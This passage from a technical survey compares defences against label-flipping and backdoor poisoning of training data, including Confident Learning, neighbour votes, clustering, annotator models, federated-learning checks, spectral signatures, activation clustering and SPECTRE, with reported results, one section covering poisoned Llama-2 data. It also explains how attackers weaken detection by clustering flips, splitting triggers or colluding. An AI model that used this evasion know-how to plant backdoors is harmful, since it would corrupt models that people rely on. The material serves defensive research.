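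The margin can be used however the errors are spread within a class, as long as they don't move the centre too far. However, one centre must be able to represent the class. If a "truck" class contains both fire engines and small white vans, the average may lie between the two groups and represent neither well. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) instead uses many centres and gives each one the most common label among the examples nearest to it. The method treats an example as malicious if it lies too far from its closest centre, and it found up to 80% of the flipped labels.

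### Confident Learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from a classifier's predicted probabilities instead of distances. The defender splits the data into four parts, trains on three and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Each class then gets its own threshold:

threshold for class j = average probability of class j over all the examples labelled j

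Among the classes whose predicted probability reaches their own threshold, the method picks the one with the highest probability as the example's likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, the method doesn't count the example. If the likely class differs from the given label, the method flags the example.

Suppose the model gives our truck a probability of 0.70 for "truck", 0.20 for "deer" and 0.10 for "car", and the thresholds are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.75. Only "truck" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the "deer" label.

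The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,000 images labelled "deer" have a likely class, and for 750 of those the likely class is "truck". That is 15%, so the method estimates that 900 of the 6,000 labels are wrong. In one version, the defender deletes the 900 images with the lowest probability of being deer.

Confident Learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, so every truck must be equally likely to be labelled "deer", whatever it looks like. Northcutt and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for many datasets, since people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. They prove that the method finds the errors exactly if the assumption holds and two more conditions are met. The model's mistakes must never push a probability across its threshold, and real deer must be more likely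 than any other class to be labelled "deer". FLIP breaks the assumption about class because the attack selects particular images to mislabel.

Confident Learning also depends on the model's predictions. On the crowd-labelled version of CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an F1 score of 55.9 for Confident Learning with a network trained on the noisy labels, and 69.8 with fixed CLIP features. SimiFeat's ranking version scored 87.5 with the same features. Dey and Islam ran Confident Learning on DINOv2 features against the FLIP attack. On dog→cat, its AUROC was close to the trimmed margin's (0.959 against 0.951), but its AUPRC was much lower (0.353 against 0.727), and the attack remained more effective after retraining.

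### Tied scores and cut-offs

With k = 20, neighbour disagreement can take only 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Dey and Islam found that 396 images in the truck→deer set had the maximum score of 1, as did 156 in the dog→cat set. The score can't rank these tied images, so their code left them in dataset order. A defender who could delete only 200 images from the truck→deer set would delete the first 200 of the 396 in that order.

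The class-centre margin has far more ties, but they do no harm. About 92% of the images score exactly zero because they are most similar to the centre of their own class. These images rank as the least suspicious, so a deletion budget never reaches them. The other 8% have about 4,000 distinct scores. Defenders who prefer to compare images with their neighbours can break ties with the similarity margin, which is the average similarity to neighbours with the strongest competing label minus the average similarity to neighbours with the assigned label.

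A cut-off that works for one score may not work for another. Flagging every image with a neighbour disagreement above 0.5 caught 91.3% of the flips on truck→deer and 67.7% on dog→cat, but also flagged more than 1,600 correct labels each time. The same cut-off on the untrimmed class-centre margin caught 4.1% and 0.2% of the flips. The margin ranked the flips better than neighbour disagreement did, but most of the flips had margin scores below 0.5.

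### Small classes and unusual examples

Neighbour checks can go wrong on small classes. If a class has eight examples and k is 20, each example has at most seven neighbours from its own class. Its disagreement is therefore at least 13/20, or 0.65, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags the whole class even if every label is correct.

Small classes also have too few images for a vote among neighbours to expose false labels. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* recommends copying the images of small classes until every class is as large as the biggest one. In its tests, this made the defence almost perfect however unequal the classes were. But if the defender makes hundreds of copies of an image with a flipped label, its 20 nearest neighbours are all copies with the same false label, so its disagreement is zero. The defender can avoid this by leaving an image's own copies out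 of its vote.

The class-centre margin gives each class one centre regardless of size, but a few flipped labels can move the centre of a small class a long way. Ten images with flipped labels make up a third of a class that has 20 correctly labelled ones, but only 0.2% of a class that has 5,000.

Confident Learning sets a separate threshold for each class, which helps when a model is less confident about some classes than others. Suppose a model rarely predicts "ambulance" with much confidence, so the threshold for that class is only 0.35, compared with 0.65 for "truck". An ambulance labelled "truck" gets a probability of 0.45 for "truck" and 0.40 for "ambulance". Only "ambulance" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the image, whereas choosing the class with the highest probability would confirm the false label.

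Every method has trouble with rare but correct examples. Photo E, the deer beside a road, is labelled correctly, but most of its neighbours are trucks. Outlier removal deletes unusual examples by design. Relabelling photo E would be worse than deleting it, because it would teach the model that a deer beside a road is a truck. Confident Learning will often leave an unusual example alone because none of the example's predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, but it can also miss a flipped label on an unusual image for the same reason. None of the scores can distinguish unusual images with correct labels from those with flipped labels, so a person has to look at them if the defender wants to keep the rare correct ones.

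### Flips that sit close together

Suppose the attacker also flips the labels of the car and four trucks near our truck. Six of our truck's ten neighbours are now labelled "deer" and four are labelled "truck".

| Score for the truck labelled "deer" | Before the nearby flips | After the nearby flips |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Label after relabelling at 0.6 | truck | deer |
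| SimiFeat ranking score (low is suspicious) | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Class-centre margin | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

The false label's disagreement now falls below a cut-off of 0.5, and relabelling leaves it unchanged. If these eleven images are one another's nearest neighbours, each of the four still labelled "truck" has seven neighbours labelled "deer" and three labelled "truck". Their disagreement is 0.7, so the defender would delete four correct labels and keep the false ones around them. The class-centre margin barely changes because five images have almost no effect on an average over thousands.

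Random errors almost never produce such a group. If each label had an independent 3% chance of being flipped to "deer", the chance that six or more of a truck's ten neighbours carried that label would be about one in seven million. But attacks that flip 3% of a dataset flip a larger share of the classes they target. In Dey and Islam's truck→deer set, 1,297 of the 5,000 trucks had false labels, or 26%. If those labels were all "deer" and scattered at random among the trucks, the chance would be about one in forty. An attack that selects similar images can raise it much higher.

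*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". A poodle's nearest neighbours are mostly other poodles, so its false label matches theirs. Only a small share of all the dog labels may be wrong, but nearly all the labels in that part of the feature space are. Drory and colleagues tested the effect of such clustering by changing 20% of the training labels in a set of handwritten digits. A network still classified almost all of the test images correctly when the changes were spread at random, but accuracy fell to about 80% when they were concentrated in groups, because test images that resembled those groups got the false labels.

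Bahri and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They prove that, with two classes, a neighbour vote identifies the wrong labels with high probability if k is within a certain range. The upper end of that range is at most a constant times n × S^D, where n is the number of examples, S is the distance between the two closest mislabelled examples and D is the number of features. With ten features, halving S can lower this limit by a factor of 1,024. The vote may still work outside the range, but the proof does not cover those cases. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the filter did well when wrong labels were spread over all the classes and worse when mislabelled examples from each class all received the same wrong label.

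Concentrated flips can mislead the models that Confident Learning relies on. Each of the four models trains on about three quarters of the flipped labels, so it can learn to classify trucks of this kind as deer. If it then gives our truck a probability of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.40 for "truck", neither probability reaches its class's threshold, and the method doesn't flag the label.

Concentrating flips in a cluster can also reduce the number an attacker needs. Tavallali and colleagues show that once a false label is the most common one in a cluster, a model that follows the majority misclassifies the whole cluster. The attack can therefore cause up to twice as many errors as flips, and small clusters need the fewest flips.

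### Choosing k

With a larger k, correctly labelled neighbours can outvote a small group of flips. If our truck's next ten neighbours are all correctly labelled trucks, raising k from 10 to 20 gives it six neighbours labelled "deer" and 14 labelled "truck". Its disagreement rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the defender catches it. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) tested a neighbour vote against a clean-label attack and found that the vote caught all the poison once k was about twice the number of poisoned examples. The vote is likely to fail if the poisoned examples outnumber the correct members of the class around them. A larger k also brings in more neighbours from other classes, and this problem is worst for small classes and classes that overlap.

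Published choices of k vary widely. Zhu and colleagues use 10, Dey and Islam use 20, and Bahri and colleagues use 50 for small datasets and 500 for larger ones. Bahri and colleagues found that a wide range of values gave similar results, but they were testing ordinary label errors. Dey and Islam tested against FLIP with DINOv2 features and got the best AUPRC at k = 200 on truck→deer and k = 50 on dog→cat.

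A defender can't calculate AUPRC, so Dey and Islam also tested rules that choose k from the scores alone. One picks the smallest k at which doubling k hardly changes the list of top suspects. On truck→deer, its AUPRC was less than 0.01 below that of the best k. On dog→cat, the gap was 0.106 when the list covered 3% or 5% of the data, and zero when it covered 10%. Another rule picks the k that divides the scores most clearly into two groups. It chose k = 1 every time, and its AUPRC was 0.42 below the best on truck→deer and 0.19 below on dog→cat. No rule they tried was reliably best, so a defender who uses neighbours should check whether the same labels look suspicious at several values of k.

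## Using clustering and dimensionality reduction to find groups of wrong labels

A label score rates one example at a time. When it flags a truck labelled "deer", the defender can't tell whether a worker made a mistake or an attacker flipped the label. Sixty similar trucks all labelled "deer" are much harder to explain as accidents, especially if two accounts supplied most of the labels. Poisoned labels often repeat in this way because an attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake usually needs many flips of the same kind. Grouping the examples makes the repetition visible. It can also expose flips that a neighbour vote misses because the flipped examples are close together and have matching labels.

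### Counting labels within clusters

The defender can look for such groups as follows:

1. Compute features for every example, preferably with a frozen encoder.
2. Reduce the hundreds of features to perhaps ten or thirty numbers per example.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on those numbers without giving it the labels.
4. Count how often each label occurs in each cluster.
5. Look at the examples whose label is in the minority in their cluster, and at a small sample from every cluster.

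The counts below are invented.

| Cluster | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "deer" | Labelled "car" | What a sample shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 60 | 12 | trucks |
| 2 | 5 | 880 | 3 | deer |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 900 | cars |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 0 | fire engines |

Cluster 3 looks like ordinary error, because people who mislabel a car call it a truck far more often than a deer. Cluster 1 shows the opposite pattern, with five times as many trucks labelled "deer" as "car". The defender should first check the 60 photographs labelled "deer" in that cluster, out of 2,654. They may find an innocent cause, such as deer standing in front of trucks.

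Cluster 4 is harder to handle because the false label is in the majority. A defender who checked only minority labels would find the two correct ones and might delete them, as a neighbour vote would. Viewing a sample from every cluster therefore helps. So does measuring which large cluster lies nearest, since a group of "deer" beside the trucks is worth checking.

The table could work well against an attack like FLIP, which concentrates its flips. The counts from Dey and Islam's truck→deer set imply that at least 1,006 of the 5,000 trucks were labeled "deer". If the clustering put the trucks together, a cell that large would be easy to notice.

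### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Clustering often fails on hundreds of features. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) tried modelling each class as a mixture of bell-shaped groups. They chose the number of groups with BIC, a statistical rule that penalises every number a model has to estimate. With too many features, BIC always selected one group, even in the poisoned class. Fully describing one more group takes 65 numbers in ten dimensions and about 74,000 in 384, the output size of the small DINOv2 encoder.

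Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the examples vary most and keeps each example's position along those directions. This can discard the direction that separates a small group from the rest. Suppose 1% of a class consists of examples with flipped labels that lie 10 units from the rest in one direction, and the variance within each group is 1. The gap adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or 0.99, to the variance in that direction, for a total of 1.99. If lighting and background produce twenty directions with a variance of 3, a defender who keeps only the top twenty directions loses the one that cleanly separates the flipped examples.

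t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods instead. It converts distances into probabilities that two examples are neighbours, then arranges points on a page so that the probabilities match as well as possible. The user sets roughly how many neighbours count. Distances between separate groups on the page mean little, and so do the groups' sizes. UMAP links each example to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones stay together. It has similar weaknesses, but it can also produce ten or more dimensions, which makes it more useful before clustering.

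A two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional data has to get some distances wrong. Even four points that are all equally far apart don't fit on a flat page, and ten such points need nine dimensions. PCA can therefore hide a group by placing it on top of another one. t-SNE and UMAP can create false groups by splitting a continuous class, and t-SNE can produce clusters from noise if the user sets the number of neighbours too low. The supplement to *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (2025) warns that its own UMAP plots may distort distances. A defender who sees a suspicious cluster should check that it is also separate in the original features and still appears under different settings.

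### Choosing a clustering algorithm

| Algorithm | What the user sets | What happens to a small group of flips |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | number of clusters | It usually joins a larger cluster |
| Gaussian mixture | number and shape of the groups, or a rule such as BIC | It can form its own group if it has enough examples to estimate a shape |
| DBSCAN | a radius, and how many examples must lie within it | It forms a cluster if it is dense enough, and otherwise counts as noise |
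| HDBSCAN | smallest allowed cluster size | It forms a cluster if it is large and distinct enough, at any density |

k-means puts every example with its nearest centre and moves the centres to shorten the total distance. Moving a centre to serve forty fire engines shortens the total very little, so the algorithm often spends it on dividing a large class. Xiang and colleagues note that splitting a class in two with k-means, as activation clustering does, often leaves backdoor images mixed with clean ones.

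DBSCAN and HDBSCAN find dense regions and don't need the number of clusters in advance. DBSCAN uses one radius everywhere, which is a problem when some classes are more varied than others. HDBSCAN handles this better, but a minimum cluster size of 50 would prevent the forty fire engines from forming their own cluster. Both methods leave isolated examples unassigned as noise. The defender should give the noise its own row in the table, because it contains isolated flips as well as rare, correctly labelled examples.

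### Deleting whole clusters

Some defences skip the inspection and delete clusters automatically. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a filter for text classifiers called CUBE. It trains a model on the suspect text, reduces the model's features to ten dimensions with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and keeps only the largest cluster for each label.

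In a test on sentences from film reviews, 10% of them poisoned, CUBE cut attack success from 100% to 15.9% when the trigger was an inserted word. Deleting exactly the poisoned sentences cut it to 12.3%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, CUBE cut success from 86.1% to 45.6%, compared with 32.5% for perfect deletion. CUBE uses the poisoned model's features, which suits these attacks because training makes the features of sentences with the same trigger more similar. A label-only backdoor puts no trigger in the training data, so these results are weak evidence of how well CUBE would work against one.

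With larger models, keeping only the biggest cluster can discard many clean examples. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested CUBE on question-answering data for the language model Llama-2. CUBE found every poisoned example in every test, but its F1 score ranged from 25 to 70. The lowest score implies that only about one in seven deleted examples was poisoned, and that CUBE deleted roughly two thirds of the dataset. Clean examples had formed separate clusters, and CUBE deleted some of them.

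Wu and colleagues used different features, based on how each example would change the model's weights, and got F1 scores of at least 93. They reduced these features to 32 dimensions with PCA, split the data into two clusters and dropped the smaller one, which works only if the poisoned examples are a minority. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that both filters averaged an F1 of 50 or less when more than half the examples were poisoned, and that neither could run on their smallest dataset. Even when most of a dataset is clean, a few dozen flipped labels can outnumber the correct ones in a rare class.

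A defender can also test a cluster before treating it as poisoned. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) finds clusters with DBSCAN, then checks whether the features at a cluster's centre make the trained model misclassify harmless examples. CUBE is still used despite its false alarms. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it to select suspect examples and does not measure how many of them are poisoned.

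### Comparing the densities of classes

Sabolić and colleagues use density models instead of dividing the data into clusters. They fit a separate model to the features that their label-free encoder produces for each class. Each model gives a high value to features that are common in its class and a low value to rare ones.

Two tests can flag a poisoned class. Suppose an attacker has stamped a small pattern on photographs from many classes and labelled them "airplane". The encoder still places these photographs near their original classes, so the airplane model gives fairly high density to trucks and deer. The first test averages the density that each class's model gives to all the examples labelled as something else, and flags a class with an unusually high average. The second test detects images so heavily altered that they resemble no other class. For each example in a class, it takes the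 highest density given by any other class's model, and it flags the class if a large enough share of those values is close to zero.

Within a flagged class, each example gets a score:

score = density under its assigned class ÷ highest density under any other class

If a stamped truck labelled "airplane" has a density of 2 under "airplane" and 8 under "truck", its score is 2/8 = 0.25. A real airplane with densities of 9 and 1 scores 9. Low scores are suspicious here, but for heavily altered images, high scores are. The defence keeps the examples that look clean, relabels the most suspicious ones with the other class that fits them best, and ignores those in between.

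On CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success to an average of 0.48% over seven attacks. For the stamped pattern, most of the reduction came from relabelling. The trigger still worked 95.9% of the time on a model trained only on the examples the filter kept. Further training on the relabelled images reduced this to 0.14%, because those images still contained the pattern and so trained the model to ignore it. Relabelling can't help in this way against a label-only backdoor.

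Flipped labels on clean photographs should still affect the test that averages densities, though less strongly if all the flips come from one class. If trucks are the only photographs wrongly labelled "deer", the deer model gives higher densities to trucks but not to the other eight classes. The test for altered images won't detect these flips, because the photographs are unaltered. Sabolić and colleagues also assume that all the poison has the same target label, and say that the whole defence fails if it misses the poisoned class, as they saw with an attack that needs very little poison.

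VIBE, the 2025 successor by Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, treats the true label of every example as unknown and alternates between estimating those labels and retraining the classifier. It doesn't have to find a poisoned class first. In tests as a detector against four attacks on CIFAR-10, it found 96% to 100% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of at most 2%.

VIBE also groups examples before training. It links each image to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into one more group than there are classes, and deletes the most distant group if its distance exceeds a set threshold. Adding this step reduced the success rate of one clean-label attack from 89.3% to 14.1%. The success rate of an attack using stamped images with wrong labels was 0.4% with or without it. The step catches images that look unlike the rest of the dataset, so it doesn't help find flipped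 labels on ordinary photographs.

### Grouping labels by annotator

A defender who knows who supplied each label can group the labels by annotator. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979 for combining doctors' conflicting records. It estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, in which each row shows how often the annotator gives each label to examples of one true class. Because the true classes are unknown, the method first estimates them by majority vote and computes every annotator's matrix from those estimates. It then uses the matrices to improve its estimate of each true class, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

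Suppose Ana labels a photograph "truck", while Ben and Cal label it "deer". Ana labels 95% of trucks correctly and calls 5% of deer trucks. Ben and Cal label 95% of deer correctly, but each calls 40% of trucks deer. If trucks and deer are equally common, the evidence for each class is:

- truck: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152
- deer: 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045

The probability that the photograph shows a truck is 0.152 ÷ 0.197, or 77%, although two of the three annotators said "deer". The matrices are also evidence about the annotators, since someone who is careful with deer but wrong about 40% of trucks is probably not just careless.

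The calculation assumes that annotators make errors independently, but colluders don't. If Ben and Cal agree on which trucks to mislabel and usually form the majority, the method may flag Ana as the bad annotator. The defender can check for collusion by counting shared mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cal label the same 1,000 photographs and each gets 40 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both mislabel about 1.6 photographs on average, so 30 shared mistakes would be a strong sign of collusion. Honest people also make the same mistakes on hard photographs, so the defender should check whether other annotators got those photographs wrong too.

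If many photographs have only one label each, the defender can use the most common label in each cluster as a rough substitute for the true class and tabulate each account's labels against it. Suppose 300 accounts label 50,000 photographs, about 167 each, and attackers flip 1,500 labels. If the flips are split evenly among 30 accounts, each has 50, or 30% of its labels, and stands out clearly. If they are split among all 300, each has only five, which could pass for ordinary error. When a single teacher model supplies every label, the defender has no other annotators to compare it with.

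### Checking participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to the model (updates) to a central server. The server has no access to the labels, so any check for wrong labels there has to use the updates. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) found that an attacker who relabels one class as another pulls the output layer's weights for those two classes against the honest participants, so that part of the update helps to separate attackers from honest participants.

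Clustering the updates works best when participants have similar data. A hospital that treats mostly children may send an unusual update even if all its labels are correct. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) compared two clustering defences, LFighter and FLAME, with a method that avoids clustering. They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 participants, eight of whom flipped all their labels. Each cell gives the share of attackers caught, then the share of honest participants wrongly excluded.

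| Defence | Even data | Moderately uneven data | Severely uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 100% / 0% | 46% / 8% | 21% / 28% |
| FLAME | 100% / 8% | 42% / 17% | not reported |
| AntiFLipper | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 96% / 0% |

In AntiFLipper, each participant reports how accurately the shared model predicts its labels for each class. The server calculates the accuracy to expect from that participant's mix of classes. Suppose the model gets 50% of cats and 90% of trucks right, and a participant's data is 80% cats and 20% trucks. The expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%. A report of 57% is close enough to raise no suspicion, even if the average participant reports 75%, while a report of 15% suggests flipped labels. On severely uneven data with no attackers, judging by unadjusted accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 participants, while AntiFLipper excluded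 none.

Attackers can lie in their reports, so the server also compares the direction of each participant's final-layer update with the median of all the updates. With this check, AntiFLipper caught every liar on moderately uneven data, but only one of 24 over three runs on severely uneven data. In the severely uneven data, a few participants held most of each class, so the attackers' own reports largely determined the accuracy that the server expected of them. Rahman and colleagues did not test attackers who collude.

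Excluding a participant also discards their correct labels. When the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, AntiFLipper still caught every attacker, but the final model was 72.1% accurate, compared with 73.6% without any defence. For the same reason, a company that bans an annotator may do better to recheck that person's labels than to delete them all.

### When nobody records who supplied a label

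Most of these checks are impossible if a dataset stores only one final label per photograph and doesn't record who chose it. The defender can still find sixty trucks labelled "deer", but can't tell whether two accounts or fifty supplied those labels. If the dataset's makers kept only the winner of a majority vote, they also discarded the disagreements that Dawid and Skene's method needs. They could preserve this evidence without revealing anyone's name by storing every individual label with a random account number.

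A defender can also use account numbers to find flipped labels that look normal in the feature space. In the ten-photograph example, both scores flagged photo I but missed photo D. If the same account labelled both photos, the defender has a reason to inspect photo D after finding photo I.

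## Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE compared with label checks

A defender who has already trained a model on the suspect data can also search the model's features for signs of a backdoor, using spectral signatures, activation clustering or SPECTRE. All three were designed for training images that contain a trigger, but SPECTRE also works against some backdoors created only by flipping labels.

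All three detectors examine one assigned class at a time. Among the examples labelled "deer", they look for a smaller group that differs from the rest, so they compare a truck labelled "deer" only with other examples that have that label. A label check tests whether another class fits an example better than its assigned one, so it also compares the mislabelled truck with other trucks.

As a result, the detectors can find altered photographs of deer that are correctly labeled, which a label check would miss because the labels aren't wrong. They can also flag a harmless group, such as deer photographed in snow. A label check would normally accept those photographs if they look more like deer than anything else.

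### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a network learns to amplify a trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. Poisoned examples should then stand out in the network's features, even if they look ordinary as pictures. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the features of all the examples with that label from one of the network's later layers, and subtract their average.
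3. Find the direction in which these features vary most, which is the first direction PCA would return.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
5. In every class, delete the examples with the highest scores. The number to delete is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

A defender who expects at most 250 poisoned images deletes 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total.

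Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures by stamping a small mark on images from one CIFAR-10 class and adding them to another class under the wrong label. With 500 poisoned images, the attacks succeeded up to 99.9% of the time. The method missed at most seven of the 500, and after retraining, the attack success rate was less than one percentage point above that of a model trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, it missed 57 in the worst case, but attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class. It failed on raw pixels, where the signal was too weak.

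### How much poison the method needs

Spectral signatures work only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in its class. Suppose a share e of the class is poisoned, and the average poisoned example lies a distance D from the average clean one. The poison then adds this much to the variance in that direction:

added variance = e × (1 − e) × D²

Suppose D is 4, and the clean examples have a variance of 1 in the poison's direction and 2 in another direction, perhaps because some deer stand in forests and others in fields.

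If 10% of the class is poisoned, the poison adds 0.10 × 0.90 × 16, or 1.44, bringing the total in its direction to 2.44. This exceeds the background direction's total of 2, so the method finds the right direction. If only 2% is poisoned, the poison adds 0.31 and the total is 1.31. The method then picks the background direction, where poisoned and clean examples have similar scores. Deleting the top 3% of the class would remove only about 3% of the poison, no better than deleting at random. In this example, the method finds the right direction only when more than about 6.7% of the class is poisoned.

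Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if D² is at least 6/e times the largest variance within either group. With a variance of 2 and 10% poison, D would have to be at least about 11. The method can still work when D is smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

An attacker can also weaken the signal by using more than one trigger pattern. If the poisoned 10% is split evenly between two patterns that shift the features in unrelated directions, each pattern adds only about 0.76 to the variance along its direction, and neither direction exceeds the background's variance of 2.

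### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divide each class into two groups instead of looking for one direction:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect the features from its last hidden layer.
2. Reduce the features of each class to ten numbers per example. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, a method related to PCA that looks for statistically independent signals.
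3. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.
4. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

Comparing the relative sizes of the clusters is the test that takes the least computation. In the activation clustering experiments, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, with the most uneven split at 70% to 30%. A class with 15% poison split into 85% and 15%. The defender therefore flags a cluster that is no larger than the share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

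The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data by comparing each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if it scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. This test is less reliable because a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses that model to classify the cluster's examples. Suppose the cluster contains 60 photographs labelled "deer", and the new model classifies 45 as trucks, 10 as deer and 5 as other things. The defender divides the number classified as their label by the number classified as the most common other class, which gives 10 ÷ 45, or 0.22. A result below 1 suggests poison. This is a label check on a whole cluster, because it tests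 whether another class fits the examples better. Chen and colleagues found it the best of the three tests, but it requires another training run.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on street signs or film reviews. In all these tests, poison made up at least 10% of the affected data.

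Smaller shares of poison are harder for k-means to separate. In the deer example, separating the poison reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by e × (1 − e) × D², the same quantity as before. This is 1.44 with 10% poison and 0.31 with 2%. If the features follow a bell curve, splitting the class in half by background reduces the average squared distance by about 1.27. k-means should therefore separate the poison at 10% and split the deer by background at 2%.

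### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Extra variance in any direction is then likely to come from poisoned examples. The table shows the effect on the deer example with 2% poison.

| | Poison direction | Background direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the clean examples | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the whole class | 1.31 | 2 |
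| Whole class, rescaled by the clean variance | 1.31 | 1 |
| Whole class, rescaled by its own variance | 1 | 1 |

After rescaling by the clean variance, the poison direction comes first. However, the defender can measure only the variance of the whole class, and rescaling by that removes the poison's signal along with the background's. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, a statistical method designed so that a minority of bad examples cannot move the result far. Its steps for one class are:

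1. Train a network on the suspect data, collect the features of the class, and keep only the k directions with the most variation.
2. Estimate the average and the variation of the clean examples with the robust estimator.
3. Rescale all the examples using that estimate.
4. Score each example by its squared position in every direction, giving more weight to directions with extra variance.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned examples, and train a new network.

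The weight of a direction in step 4 is:

weight = exp(4 × (its variance − 1) ÷ (largest variance − 1))

In the deer example, the score gives the poison direction about 55 times the weight of the background direction. If the poison is spread over several directions, the score includes all of them. Hayase and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones on 250 poisoned images that had two trigger patterns. It missed 30 of the images, while a score using only the strongest direction missed 97 and one weighting all directions equally missed 69.

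The choice of k also matters. If k is too small, SPECTRE may drop the poison direction. If k is too large, there are too few images to estimate the variation well, since the network produced 4,096 features and each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k, re-estimates the variation without the suspects for each, and keeps the value with the highest average score. Over many attacks, this found 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, compared with 76.5% and none when k was fixed at 20.

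Running the same calculation on every class also identifies the attacker's target class, which has the highest average score. This identification was correct in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three detectors on CIFAR-10, using truck images that had a trigger and the label "deer". The table gives attack success before and after each defence.

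| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels, one per image | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Faint waves | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Faint waves | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

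When 125 images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in place. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to delete from, but they deleted its members at random instead of using any of Chen and colleagues' tests.

The robust estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. SPECTRE found 124 of 125 poisoned images with faint waves when it used the robust estimate, and 67 when it used an ordinary one.

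SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in nine tests where the altered images had correct labels. In one test with 125 such images, spectral signatures found 28 and activation clustering found 20.

These results depend on the defender knowing roughly how many images are poisoned, because that number determines how many to delete. The spectral signatures method also requires this estimate.

### Tests on label-only backdoors

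Jha and colleagues tested all three detectors against FLIP, their label-only attack. The table shows attack success with 1,000 flipped labels on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger used at test time | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint waves | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| Patches in the four corners | 99.5% | 99.6% | 96.0% | 0.7% |
| Three pixels | 21.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

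The two older detectors removed only the three-pixel attack, which was already weak. With 1,500 flipped labels and the wave trigger, they left attack success at 79.4% and 86.3%, and the results varied a lot between runs. SPECTRE reduced attack success to 1.7%, and Jha and colleagues recommend it to practitioners.

Dey and Islam repeated the SPECTRE test on truck→deer with 1,500 flips and got nearly the same result. They then compared SPECTRE with the trimmed class-centre margin on frozen DINOv2 features. For each defence, they deleted the suspected examples and retrained the model three times.

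| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| truck→deer, class-centre margin | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| dog→cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
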